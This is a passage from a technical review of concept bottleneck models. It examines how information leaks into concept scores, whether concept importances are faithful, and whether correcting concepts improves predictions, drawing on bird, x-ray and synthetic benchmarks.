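$$\text{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\big(I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y),\,0\big)}{H(y)}.$$

In the four-value example, the target's entropy is $H(y)=\ln 4$. The score fully determines the target, so $I(\hat c;y)=\ln 4$. The true concept is independent of the target, so $I(c;y)=0$. The leakage is $(\ln 4-0)/\ln 4=1$, the highest possible value.

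Interconcept leakage is about what the scores reveal of each other. It scales the mutual information by the entropies of the two quantities, $N(a,b)=I(a;b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$, and compares scores with true concepts:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j),\,0\big).$$

Some concepts tend to occur together, as sclerosis and narrow joint spaces do in arthritic knees, and the second term accounts for this. A link between the scores counts as leakage only if it is stronger than the link between the true concepts. Such a link can help a model because it gives the label predictor another source of information about a concept that the encoder predicts badly. CTL is averaged over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts to give one value of each for the whole model.

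To check that the scores measure something that matters, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy a model loses when a person replaces every concept with its true value. Across eight datasets or dataset versions, the correlation between this loss and CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. CTL could also distinguish between models with almost identical ordinary accuracy. The correlation with ICL was usually lower, and Parisini and colleagues regard leakage about the target as the main problem.

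A different measure asks what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, both use

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

where $c$ and $\hat c$ now stand for the whole set of concepts and scores. In the four-value example this is $\ln 4$, so the two approaches agree. They can disagree elsewhere, and each has a blind spot.

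CTL is a net figure, so it is zero if an encoder loses information about its concept but picks up the same amount about the target from elsewhere in the image. The comparison with the concept oracle has the same weakness. The conditional measure would detect the added information because it does not subtract the information lost.

But the conditional measure can't exceed $H(y\mid c)$, the uncertainty about the target that remains once the true concepts are known. When the concepts fully determine the target, the measure is zero whatever the scores contain. This happens with the class-level bird labels, where Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor trained on the true concepts named every species correctly. So the conditional measure will always show no leakage on the most common benchmark for these models. CTL can still detect some there, because it compares each score only with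 its own concept. However, CTL also counts information about the target that a score gets from another concept in the set.

Both quantities are difficult to estimate from data. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts and the scores together, then compare their losses. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected, but some were negative, which the true quantity can't be. Ragkousis and Parbhoo try to locate leakage as well as measure it. They grow a decision tree on the true concepts until it can't usefully divide the cases any further. If a soft score can still split one of the resulting groups by target, it must contain information that the yes/no values lack, and the reduction in entropy from the split estimates how much.

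Makonnen and colleagues class leakage as a form of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a correlation that happens to hold in its training data. Espinosa Zarlenga would distinguish the two, because any neural network can learn shortcuts, with or without concepts. The four-value example supports this distinction, because its encoder recognises the target itself without using an accidental correlation, and the score would leak just as much on new data.

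### Four conditions that make it worse

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to identify four causes of leakage. Their datasets were an extended version of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial numbers, two collections of computer-generated images of simple shapes (dSprites and 3dshapes), the bird photographs, and HAM10K. HAM10K is a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones.

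One cause is weak supervision of the concepts, meaning a small $\lambda$. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, as the four-value example suggests, but it never reached zero, and each type of model had its own minimum. Beyond a $\lambda$ of about 10, training began to fail in other ways. On the artificial numbers, only three of five training runs got more than 90% of the targets right at each of the values 10, 20 and 50. On 3dshapes, leakage in the models that pass on probabilities rose again to well above its minimum. So $\lambda$ has a best range, but a model inside that range may still leak.

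Another cause is a score that can express more than the concept needs. Models that pass on logits leaked more than models that pass on probabilities. Their minimum leakage was higher on every dataset, and raising $\lambda$ did less to reduce it. Logits and probabilities carry exactly the same information, because the sigmoid turns each logit into a different probability. The difference in leakage probably arises because an encoder can space logits far apart with little effect on the concept loss. Suppose the four-value encoder outputs logits of 10, 11, 12 and 13 when the concept is present, and -10, -11, -12 and -13 when it is absent. The levels are a full unit apart, so a label predictor can easily distinguish them, but as probabilities they are all within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. The average concept loss is about 0.000018, and this code would lower the joint training loss for any $\lambda$ below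 roughly 79,000. Koh and colleagues' joint model for the birds passes on logits.

Concept embedding models leave even more room for extra information, because they pass the label predictor a vector for each concept, while the concept loss applies only to the probability derived from that vector. On the birds, Parisini and colleagues found that such a model keeps essentially the same accuracy when up to 90% of its concepts are removed. They also found that raising $\lambda$ made the probabilities cleaner but made the vectors carry more information about other concepts, so a person reading the probabilities would see an improvement that the label predictor's input doesn't share. On the birds and the artificial numbers, the vector for a concept's true state also carried more information about the target than the vector for its false state, and this difference was largest in models trained with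 interventions. When a person enters the true value in such a model, the label predictor may therefore receive extra information about the target along with the concept.

Incomplete concepts are a third cause. Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts from each dataset, which lowered the accuracy that a label predictor could reach from the true values:

| Dataset | Concepts kept | Accuracy from all true concepts | Accuracy from those kept |
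|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | 2 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 3 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 4 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| Birds | 22 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 10 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained joint models with soft concepts at three levels of $\lambda$ on each dataset. Leakage was higher with the incomplete concept set than with the complete one in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. At low $\lambda$, the models with missing concepts predicted the target about as accurately as the models with all of them, so leakage had almost fully compensated for the missing concepts.

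In Mahinpei and colleagues' two-concept model, the missing information leaked into the two concept scores. The target also depended on a third concept, which had no labels. All three concepts were independent, so a clean score for one would predict another with an AUC of 0.5. Instead, each of the two scores predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers then added a third, unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept, but it didn't do so reliably. Across training runs, that unit predicted the concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4. A complete set of labelled concepts reduces leakage in joint training but doesn't end it. With labels for all three concepts, each score still predicted the other two with AUCs above 0.6.

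The last cause is a label predictor too simple for the task. Researchers often choose a linear one because its weights are easy to read, but it can't compute every function of the concepts. For example, a target might be true when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor given the true concept values can get at most three of the four combinations right. But suppose the encoder outputs 0.1 for both concepts when both are absent, 0.6 for both when both are present, and 0.9 for the present concept and 0.4 for the absent one when only one is present. Thresholding at 0.5 still recovers every concept, but the scores now add up to 0.2, 1.2 and 1.3, so a linear predictor can solve the task by checking whether the sum is above 1.25. The encoder does the part of the computation that the label predictor can't, and the predictor's weights don't show it.

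Parisini and colleagues tested this by adding non-linear terms to the targets of three artificial datasets and keeping the label predictor linear. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, and a high $\lambda$ generally didn't make up for it. One of the datasets is doubtful, however. The new target for the artificial numbers is true when $c_1+c_2+c_3-c_1c_2\ge 2$, meaning that the third concept and at least one of the other two are present. A linear predictor can compute that exactly by checking if $c_1+c_2+2c_3$ is at least 3, yet they report that theirs reached only 68.7% when given the true concepts. Either the published formula differs from the one they used or something else limited that predictor. The other two datasets supply six of the nine comparisons, and the mechanism doesn't depend on any of these results.

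### Sufficient but not minimal

Almost all of these cases come back to what the concept loss rewards. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the problem with two terms from statistics. A score is sufficient for a concept if it keeps all the information that the input holds about that concept. It is minimal if it keeps nothing else, which they write as

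$$I(\hat c_j;x\mid c_j)=0,$$

so that for someone who knows the true concept, the score reveals nothing more about the input. Training a score to predict a concept pushes it towards sufficiency, by increasing $I(\hat c_j;c_j)$. Nothing in that objective asks for minimality. In the worst case, they point out, a score could encode the entire input and still satisfy it. Their remedy is to add a penalty for the excess information to the training loss.

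The argument is strongest for logits and vectors. When a model passes on probabilities, the concept loss discourages leakage somewhat, because it reaches zero only when scores are exactly 0 or 1, which leaves no intermediate values to encode the target. In the four-value example, this penalty is 0.299 nats. But the loss penalises doubt about the concept regardless of what the doubt encodes, and a code with closely spaced values involves very little doubt. Where the image doesn't settle whether the concept is present, the best score is between 0 and 1, and it can vary from image to image without increasing the loss.

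Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much unwanted information the scores keep. They chose some properties of the images as concepts and left others out, then measured what share of the uncertainty about an omitted property the scores removed for someone who already knew the true concepts. In one test on computer-generated scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size. The scores of a concept bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and walls, which were relevant to the task. An ordinary network's internal values removed 45.5%, so supervising the concepts helped. On the bird images it made no difference. Both figures were 3.8%, probably because the chosen concepts already provide a lot of information about the omitted ones.

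They repeated the measurement for properties irrelevant to the task. In the same scenes, the bottleneck model's scores removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, about as much as for the relevant colours. The scores kept some of this information even though neither the concept loss nor the target loss rewards a model for keeping it.

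## Do the importances given to concepts match their true importance?

Extra information in a concept score can also distort how important the concept appears to be. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. If the score for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, the label predictor may give it a large weight, and a doctor would mistake that weight for the importance of tumour grade.

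Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this problem in the bird models. They calculated how much each concept contributed to the species predictions of sequential and joint models, and compared the results with those of the concept oracle.

### Dividing a prediction among the concepts

Their method, Integrated Gradients, compares an input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for "no information". Let $s$ be the vector of concept scores, $b$ the baseline and $F(s)$ the label predictor's output for one species. The method moves from $b$ to $s$ in a straight line and adds up how strongly the output responds to each score along the way:

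$$\text{IG}_j(s)=(s_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}\big(b+t(s-b)\big)\,dt$$

The contributions add up to $F(s)-F(b)$, so the method divides the whole change in output among the concepts.

Koh and colleagues used a linear label predictor for the birds, $F(s)=\beta+\sum_j w_js_j$. Its output responds to score $j$ with the same strength $w_j$ everywhere, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{IG}_j(s)=w_j\,(s_j-b_j).$$

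A concept with a weight of 2, a score of 0.9 and a baseline of 0 contributes 1.8.

Other attribution methods give the same result here. Resetting one score to its baseline lowers the output by exactly $w_j(s_j-b_j)$, and multiplying the gradient by the score gives the same number when the baseline is zero. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proves that all three methods are optimal at a network's penultimate layer, by measures such as how the output changes when one deletes or inserts concepts. For the birds, the baseline and the contents of the scores therefore matter more than the choice between these methods, which is unlikely to be the problem.

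### The bird comparison

Margeloiu and colleagues measured agreement with the coefficient of determination, $R^2$, which is 1 when one set of contributions predicts the other perfectly and 0 when it doesn't help predict it. $R^2$ was 0.47 ± 0.04 between the oracle and the sequential model, and 0.24 ± 0.07 between the oracle and the joint model. If these are squared correlations, the correlations are about 0.69 and 0.49.

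They give a third $R^2$, 0.07 ± 0.04, between the sequential model and a model with the subscript "int", which they don't define. It could be a misprint for "jnt" (joint) or "ind" (independent), but joint seems likelier. The independent model has the same label predictor as the oracle, and Koh and colleagues' encoder got about 97% of the bird concepts right, so the independent model's contributions should be close to the oracle's. It would then be odd for the sequential model to have an $R^2$ of 0.07 with the independent model and 0.47 with the oracle. If "int" does mean joint, the sequential and joint models agree with each other even less than either does with the oracle. That's possible, because if the oracle accounted for everything they had in common, the expected figure would be $0.47\times0.24$, or about 0.11.

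Margeloiu and colleagues expected the targets to depend on the concepts as they do in the oracle. Because agreement with the oracle was low, they concluded that the models use predicted concepts as proxies for information about the target. This comparison is the basis for their claim that joint training gives concepts the wrong importance.

### Other reasons for a low R²

This conclusion depends on the oracle's contributions being correct, but the oracle is a trained model too. Its weights show how one label predictor learned to use the concept labels, and another predictor might be just as accurate but use them differently. The comparison also favours independent training by design, since an independent model shares the oracle's weights and would do well even if those weights were wrong.

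The inputs may also differ. The oracle receives zeros and ones, whereas Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the label predictor. Margeloiu and colleagues don't state which format they used, or which baseline they chose for the label predictor. With logits and a baseline of zero, two models could make identical predictions but get very different attributions.

Suppose there are four concepts and a bird has only the first two. The oracle's weights are $(2,1,-2,-1)$, so the contributions are $(2,1,0,0)$. The absent concepts contribute nothing because their value equals the baseline. A second label predictor receives a logit of 5 for each present concept and −5 for each absent one, and its weights are $(0.2,0.1,-0.2,-0.1)$. It gives the same output as the oracle for every combination of concepts, but its contributions for this bird are $(1,0.5,1,0.5)$. The squared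 correlation between the two sets of contributions is 0.09. They differ because the second predictor's baseline is a logit of zero, which means a probability of 0.5. This baseline represents "unsure" instead of "absent", so the absence of a concept counts as evidence.

This could matter a good deal for the bird data. The 112 concepts fall into 28 groups of mutually exclusive values, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, so any one bird lacks at least three quarters of the concepts.

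Ordinary encoder errors would lower the agreement even without leakage. Suppose two concepts always occur together, and their scores have independent errors, one with four times the variance of the other. The best linear predictor then gives the noisier score a quarter of the other's weight. The oracle receives both concepts without noise, so there is no reason for it to weight one more than the other. A sequential model that gives the noisier score less weight would therefore differ from the oracle, even though its weights are appropriate for its inputs.

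### When two concepts carry the same information

Redundant concepts cause a more basic problem. Suppose that $c_1=c_2$ and $c_3=c_4$ in every image, and that two label predictors have these weights:

| | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | $c_4$ | $c_1$ and $c_2$ together | $c_3$ and $c_4$ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both models compute $2c_1+2c_3$, so they make the same prediction for every image. With a baseline of zero, each concept's contribution equals its weight for a bird that has all four concepts. The $R^2$ between the two models' contributions is exactly 0, even though the total for each redundant pair is the same in both. We couldn't tell from any amount of such data whether $c_1$ or $c_2$ is the important one.

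The bird concepts probably contain a lot of redundancy of this kind. Because the labels are class-level, any two concepts that occur in exactly the same species have identical labels throughout the dataset. Mutually exclusive values are another source of redundancy. If every bird had exactly one of the listed wing colours, adding 1 to the weight of every wing colour and subtracting 1 from the intercept would not change any prediction.

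Even when a difference in weights can't be detected from the data, it can still affect what happens when someone edits a concept. If a person changes only $c_1$, for example, the output of model A changes by 2, while the output of model B stays the same.

Margeloiu and colleagues don't report an $R^2$ between two oracles trained from different random seeds, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect without leakage. They also don't add up contributions over related concepts, which would have removed the disagreement in the table. Different seeds may not explain much of the gap, because fitting a linear layer to fixed inputs has no separate local optima. Different starting points should lead to similar predictions, but redundant concepts can still end up with different weights.

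None of these problems obviously explains why the joint model agrees with the oracle less than the sequential model does. Both models have the same redundant concepts and presumably pass on scores in the same format. One would expect the drop from 0.47 to 0.24 if joint training puts more information about the target into the scores. The drop is better evidence of leakage than either figure alone, but it doesn't measure how far the importances are from the truth.

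### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers don't need an oracle to know the concepts' true importance if they write the rule for the target themselves. Mahinpei and colleagues did this with artificial numbers. Their rule requires at least two of three independent concepts to be present, so all three are equally important. In the jointly trained models, however, the first concept appeared more important than it is under the true rule, though the researchers don't report by how much. Leakage between the predicted scores can explain this, because the weight on one score then also reflects the other concepts. Redundancy among the true concepts is ruled out by their independence.

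Mahinpei and colleagues found a larger distortion in a concept whitening model, a related design that assigns concepts to separate internal dimensions and removes the correlations between them. The model had to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They assigned one dimension to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", which matter equally for this task. The final layer gave these dimensions weights of 0.874 and 0.056, so a reader would wrongly conclude that being a 2 hardly matters.

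Leakage into the two labelled dimensions may not be the main cause. The model had six other dimensions with no assigned concept, and one or more of them could have carried information about twos to the final layer, leaving the labelled dimension with little to add. The result also comes from a single training run, which the researchers picked because both concepts had aligned well with their dimensions, whereas in most runs only one did. Whatever the cause, the weights were misleading, and the usual checks on this type of model had not revealed a problem.

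*Measuring What Matters* provides a newer set of artificial tasks that would allow a broader test. Its program draws fictional robots of two types, each described by nine yes/no features, such as whether the head is square or round. The researcher sets the probability of each type for every combination of features, and so chooses which features matter. The program can also split foot shape into ten subtypes, so researchers could check whether the total importance of the feet stays the same when the concepts become finer.

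### Do equally good models agree?

Nobody knows the true importances for the birds, but we can check whether different models give similar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga compared weights between models trained on 22 of the 112 concepts, all with linear label predictors. He trained independent models and hybrids, which had 500 unlabelled units. One of the hybrids had an extra training loss that rewards correct predictions when all the concepts have their true values. For each species, he counted how many of the five largest weights in one model were also among the five largest in an independent model.

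| Model compared with an independent model | Largest weights shared, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Independent, different seed | 4.45 ± 0.75 |
| Hybrid with the extra loss | 4.31 ± 0.86 |
| Hybrid without the extra loss | 2.01 ± 0.21 |

The hybrid with the extra loss agrees with an independent model almost as well as a second independent model does, and it identifies the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the hybrid should count as interpretable if the independent model does. He got similar results with shorter and longer lists of weights, until the lists were so long that random ones overlapped just as much.

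The comparison shows that a model can have a large channel for extra information and still rank its concepts much as an independent model does, though the result without the extra loss shows that this doesn't always happen. But chance could account for much of the overlap of 4.31. The 22 concepts come from seven groups of mutually exclusive values, so a species has at most seven of them. If the largest weights for a species fall on concepts that it has, two models that each picked five of those seven at random would share 3.6 on average. Espinosa Zarlenga's random comparison draws from the whole bottleneck, where the expected overlap is much lower.

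A list of the five largest weights is also a poor guide to how much of a prediction comes from the concepts. The unlabelled units have no fixed scale, so a unit whose values are ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. And 500 small contributions can easily add up to more than five large ones. Much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes through these units. To find their share, one would have to total the contributions of the 22 concepts and the 500 units separately and compare the two.

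Two models can give concepts identical weights that don't match the concepts' true importance. Models trained on the same noisy labels can learn the same mistake, and equal weights can apply to concept scores that carry different information. Agreement does show that a user would get much the same explanation from either model, which is useful. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because it may come from leakage or only from redundant concepts.

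Models trained from different seeds can agree much less when both halves of the model are trained together. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that are about equally accurate but may work differently. As one baseline, they trained ten bottleneck models per dataset from different seeds and kept those whose combined error on concepts and targets was within 0.03 of the best. They weighted the average concept error and the target error equally, which is close to Koh and colleagues' setting for the bird dataset.

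They measured importance with SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a concept to different subsets of the others. For a linear predictor with independent inputs, this is again the weight times the distance from a baseline, here the average score. They then listed each model's ten most important concepts across the dataset and counted the different concepts on all the lists. Full agreement would give 10. They counted 51 on the birds and 43 on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes. If ten models had chosen at random, the expected counts would be about 68 (assuming the usual 112 bird concepts) and 61, so the models were closer to chance than to full agreement.

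This measure probably exaggerates the instability. If many concepts are about equally important over 200 species, tiny differences decide which ones rank in the top ten, and redundant concepts can replace one another. Espinosa Zarlenga's independent label predictors were also more likely to agree because they all learned from the same true values, whereas in joint training the scores themselves change from run to run.

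Feng and colleagues see the variety as useful because a user could choose the accurate model whose reasons make the most sense. They also trained sets of models with a reward for having different concept scores, which raised the counts to 63 and 59. Some of the resulting models recognise a beaver mainly by what it lacks, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relies on its small size and chewing teeth. The models predicted all of these concepts correctly. The importance of the teeth for recognising a beaver therefore depends on the model, even among accurate models with correct concepts.

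### Important concepts that aren't in the picture

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) checked whether the concepts a model ranks as most important are present in the image. They used a post-hoc bottleneck model, which builds its concepts from a classifier that has already been trained. For each concept, it finds a direction in the classifier's internal activations that separates images with the concept from images without it. An image's positions along these directions are its concept scores, and a linear layer predicts the species from these scores.

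When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by weight times score, the top concept was present in 49.3% of the bird photographs, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. Ranking by weight alone gave 39.2%. Ranking by score alone gave 84.3%, but as they point out, a concept with a high score may not affect the prediction much, because its weight may be small.

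They take the 49.3% as a sign of poor explanations. Part of it may be legitimate, because a negative weight times a negative score is a positive contribution. The lack of a white throat can be a good reason to call a bird a redstart, and Feng and colleagues treat such cases as ordinary evidence by exclusion. In the earlier example with logits, half of the credit went to absent concepts even though the model made no mistakes. The problem is an explanation that lists "white throat" without adding that the bird doesn't have one. The percentage doesn't separate cases where the model used a concept's absence as evidence from cases where it wrongly detected the concept.

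Aysel and colleagues also compared each concept's weights for the 200 species with the species' concept labels. For black eyes the cosine similarity was −0.63, as if the classifier treated black eyes as evidence against the species that have them. The sign may be meaningless, however, because this type of classifier computes probabilities from the differences between species' scores. Adding the same amount to the black-eye weight of every species changes no prediction, but it does change the similarity and could make it positive.

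The names themselves can also be empty. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, examine models that take features $h(x)$ from an existing vision network and compute concept scores from them with a linear encoder $W_c$. If the label predictor $W_f$ is linear too, the two steps merge into one:

$$W_fW_c\,h(x)=W\,h(x)$$

With enough concepts, the combined matrix $W$ can match whatever an ordinary linear classifier would learn, regardless of the concepts' names. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and the model still classified 100 kinds of object with more than 85% accuracy. It also passed 85% with terms from Roman law, and "jurisprudentes" was among the most important concepts for one photograph. The contributions correctly describe the label predictor's arithmetic, but they don't show what is in the picture.

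Adding a non-linear step to the encoder, so that the two matrices could no longer merge, lowered accuracy with the irrelevant concepts by roughly 25 points, to around 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so a model that only partly passes this test of its concepts can still produce a confident ranking of meaningless words.

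## Does correcting a concept correct the prediction?

A radiologist who corrects the model on a bone spur wants a more accurate grade, whatever weight the model gives to spurs. Margeloiu and colleagues give less evidence about intervenability than about their other two goals. They ran no intervention experiment, but reprinted a figure from Koh and colleagues and wrote that joint and sequential models respond to corrections less well than independent ones. In their caption for the same figure, they wrote the opposite, that intervenability in joint and sequential models "is better than that of the independent CBM". The original results match the text, so the caption is presumably a mistake.

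They suspect that the cause is one-hot encoding, which turns a property such as wing colour into a row of yes/no concepts, one per colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the x-ray concepts are grades, and the independent model does best after full correction there too.

By the end of their argument, "inferior" to the independent model has turned into a suggestion that joint models may not be intervenable at all. These are different claims, and a definition from Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, helps to keep them apart. They define intervenability as the average drop in target loss after an edit:

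$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_Y(f(\hat c),y)-L_Y(f(c'),y)\big]$$

Here $\hat c$ is the encoder's output and $c'$ is the same set of concepts after a person has changed some of them. A positive value means that edits help on average. A joint model's value can be lower than an independent model's and still be well above zero. The average is over edits as well as images, so the value also depends on which concepts the person changes and whether those changes are correct.

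### Corrections on the x-rays

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying true concept values from the dataset. They corrected each of the ten concepts separately on validation images and ranked them by how much the correction helped. They then corrected the concepts in that order on every test image, starting with the most helpful. The first two corrections reduced severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, and the joint model with $\lambda=1$ improved substantially along with the others.

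Only one model got worse when true concept values replaced its predicted ones. It was a joint model trained as a control with $\lambda=0.01$, and its error rose slightly. The bird models use the same $\lambda$, but it is a much weaker constraint here because the loss sums over ten concepts instead of 112. Training therefore nearly ignored the concepts, and nobody would choose that setting for a model meant for correction.

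The independent model performs slightly worse than the other two before any corrections, but better once all ten concepts are correct. Koh and colleagues attribute this to corrections bringing the independent label predictor's input closer to its training data while moving the other two predictors' inputs further from theirs.

When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a single linear layer, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. This happened even in the independent model, whose label predictor is trained on the true concept values, and they did not explain why. One possible explanation is that severity isn't a weighted sum of the grades, so a linear layer fits it poorly. That poor fit would add little to the total error while the encoder's errors dominate, but it would account for most of the error that remains once the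 true grades are substituted.

These results probably overstate the gain from correcting concepts somewhat. For participants who never reached grade 2, eight of the ten "true" values are zeros that the researchers filled in. Entering them gives the model a hint that the study never found arthritis in that person, which a radiologist looking at a single x-ray couldn't supply. But most of the remaining values come from one reader rather than a consensus, so the gain doesn't depend on perfect expertise. Koh and colleagues take this to suggest that one radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, though they add that only studies with people could show it.

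### Editing a logit

To correct a concept, a person has to replace the model's predicted value with another number. If the label predictor reads probabilities, they can enter 1 for "present". But the sequential and joint bird models pass logits to the label predictor, and a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore entered the 95th percentile of that concept's logits across the training images for "present", and the 5th percentile for "absent".

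They call this ad hoc, and it could do harm because the bird concepts are, on average, absent about nine times as often as they are present. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of images and the encoder ranks the images perfectly. The 95th percentile then falls in the middle of the images that have the concept, so it is a typical value for "present". The 5th percentile, however, is lower than the logits of about 94% of the images without the concept, so a person who merely confirms that a concept is absent gives the label predictor an extreme value. The rarest concepts occur in ten of the 200 species, or about 5% of images. For them, the 95th percentile falls on the border between having the concept and lacking it, so a person who enters "present" gives the label predictor an ambiguous value.

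Koh and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in groups, assuming that a person who knows the wing colour can settle every wing-colour concept at once. They chose the groups in random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question, and it took several groups to produce a large gain. In the main text, they write that they corrected only visible concepts, but in the appendix they write that they set the hidden ones to zero, which would mark a hidden red wing as not red.

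The independent model improved most from these corrections, the sequential model improved less, and the joint model did not improve. Koh and colleagues then trained another joint model with the same $\lambda$, but connected its label predictor to the probabilities instead of the logits. This model improved when they corrected its concepts. Before any correction, however, it got the species wrong 22.4% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the original joint model. That difference is somewhat more than half of the original joint model's advantage over the sequential model.

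This comparison shows that joint training alone doesn't make a model impossible to correct, but it doesn't show why the original joint model failed. The percentile edit can't be the only cause, since the sequential model improved with the same kind of edit. Joint training may have put information about the species into the logits, which the edit then erased. Using probabilities avoids the percentile edit but also leaves less room for leakage, so either change could explain the improvement. On the evidence that Margeloiu and colleagues cite, joint models are less intervenable than independent ones, and one joint bird model isn't intervenable with one method of editing.

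Sequential training doesn't guarantee that correcting concepts will improve predictions either. Marcinkevičs and colleagues sequentially trained bottleneck models on the activations of already trained networks, using two large collections of chest x-rays. The models predicted whether the radiologist's report mentioned any finding, and the concepts were 13 more specific labels. Replacing the predicted concepts with their true values either had no effect on performance or made it worse. The same happened on artificial data with an incomplete concept set.

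Their accuracy figures suggest a reason. On one of the chest x-ray collections, the sequential model predicted the target with an AUC of 0.819, better than the joint model's 0.786. But its scores predicted the concepts with an average AUC of only 0.597, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Since the scores predict the target well but the concepts poorly, they must contain a good deal of information besides the concepts, which a correction overwrites.

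### The same accuracy, a different response

Accuracy before correction gives little warning of such failures. Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of joint models that were almost equally accurate on both concepts and targets, and then gave each model all the true concept values. Their intervention score is

$$S_{\text{int}}=A_{\text{ref}}-A_{\text{corr}}.$$

$A_{\text{corr}}$ is the accuracy of the model's label predictor when it receives the true concepts. $A_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy, on the same input, of a label predictor with the same design that was trained on true concepts. Subtracting $A_{\text{corr}}$ from $A_{\text{ref}}$ rather than from 100% avoids penalizing the model for errors that its label predictor could not have learned to avoid. A score of zero means that the model uses the true concepts as well as a predictor trained on them.

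| Data | What the model passes on | Concept accuracy | Target accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial numbers | Probabilities, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Artificial numbers | Logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda=5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda=0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda=0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
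| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda=0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

The most striking pair is the two 3dshapes models, which both pass on probabilities and differ only in $\lambda$. To the nearest tenth of a percent, both have 100% accuracy on concepts and targets. A person checking the second model would find nothing to correct, but entering the correct values of all six concepts anyway would lower its target accuracy from 100% to about 33%. This trained network behaves like the four-value example, in which correct entries erased the code for the target.

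Parisini and colleagues conclude from such cases that a model that responds badly to interventions always has leakage, but a model that responds well may have it too. They describe a bad response as a test for leakage with perfect specificity but poor sensitivity.

The claim about bad responses is too strong, because a correction can fail without leakage. For example, a regression model with one concept might have an underconfident encoder that always outputs 0.4 when the concept is absent and 0.6 when it is present, with targets of 0 and 1 respectively. The score carries exactly the same information as the concept, so nothing has leaked. A linear label predictor learns $f(s)=5(s-0.4)$ and makes no errors. If someone then replaces 0.6 with the true concept value, 1, the model predicts 3 instead of 1, because 1 lies outside the range of scores the predictor was trained on.

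A trained model can also fail to respond to corrections for reasons that have little to do with leakage. *Measuring What Matters* describes an example with fictional robots. The model, a variant called ProbCBM, replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". These vectors learn to match the concept detector, which is no better than chance for two of the three concepts that determine the robot's type. The "present" and "absent" vectors for each of those two concepts therefore end up nearly identical, and a correction barely changes the prediction, even though people would most want to correct the concepts that the model can't detect.

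A bad response to correction is still good evidence of leakage when the concept predictions are nearly perfect, as in the matched pairs, because underconfidence and poor detection are then much less plausible explanations.

### Why a rising curve isn't proof

The claim about good responses is better supported. In a concept embedding model, correcting a concept only selects one of its two vectors, and both can carry information about the target. Parisini and colleagues found that such models could have an intervention score close to zero despite severe leakage.

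Marcinkevičs and colleagues intervened on ordinary networks that have no concept layer. They trained a probe to read the concepts from a network's internal activations. To set a concept to a new value, they searched for activations close to the original ones from which the probe would read that value, then passed them through the rest of the network. On the chest x-rays, this didn't help at first. After they fine-tuned the later layers to predict well from edited activations, corrections helped these networks more than they helped the joint bottleneck model. A network can therefore respond well to concept corrections without predicting from the concepts alone, so intervenability doesn't imply predictability.

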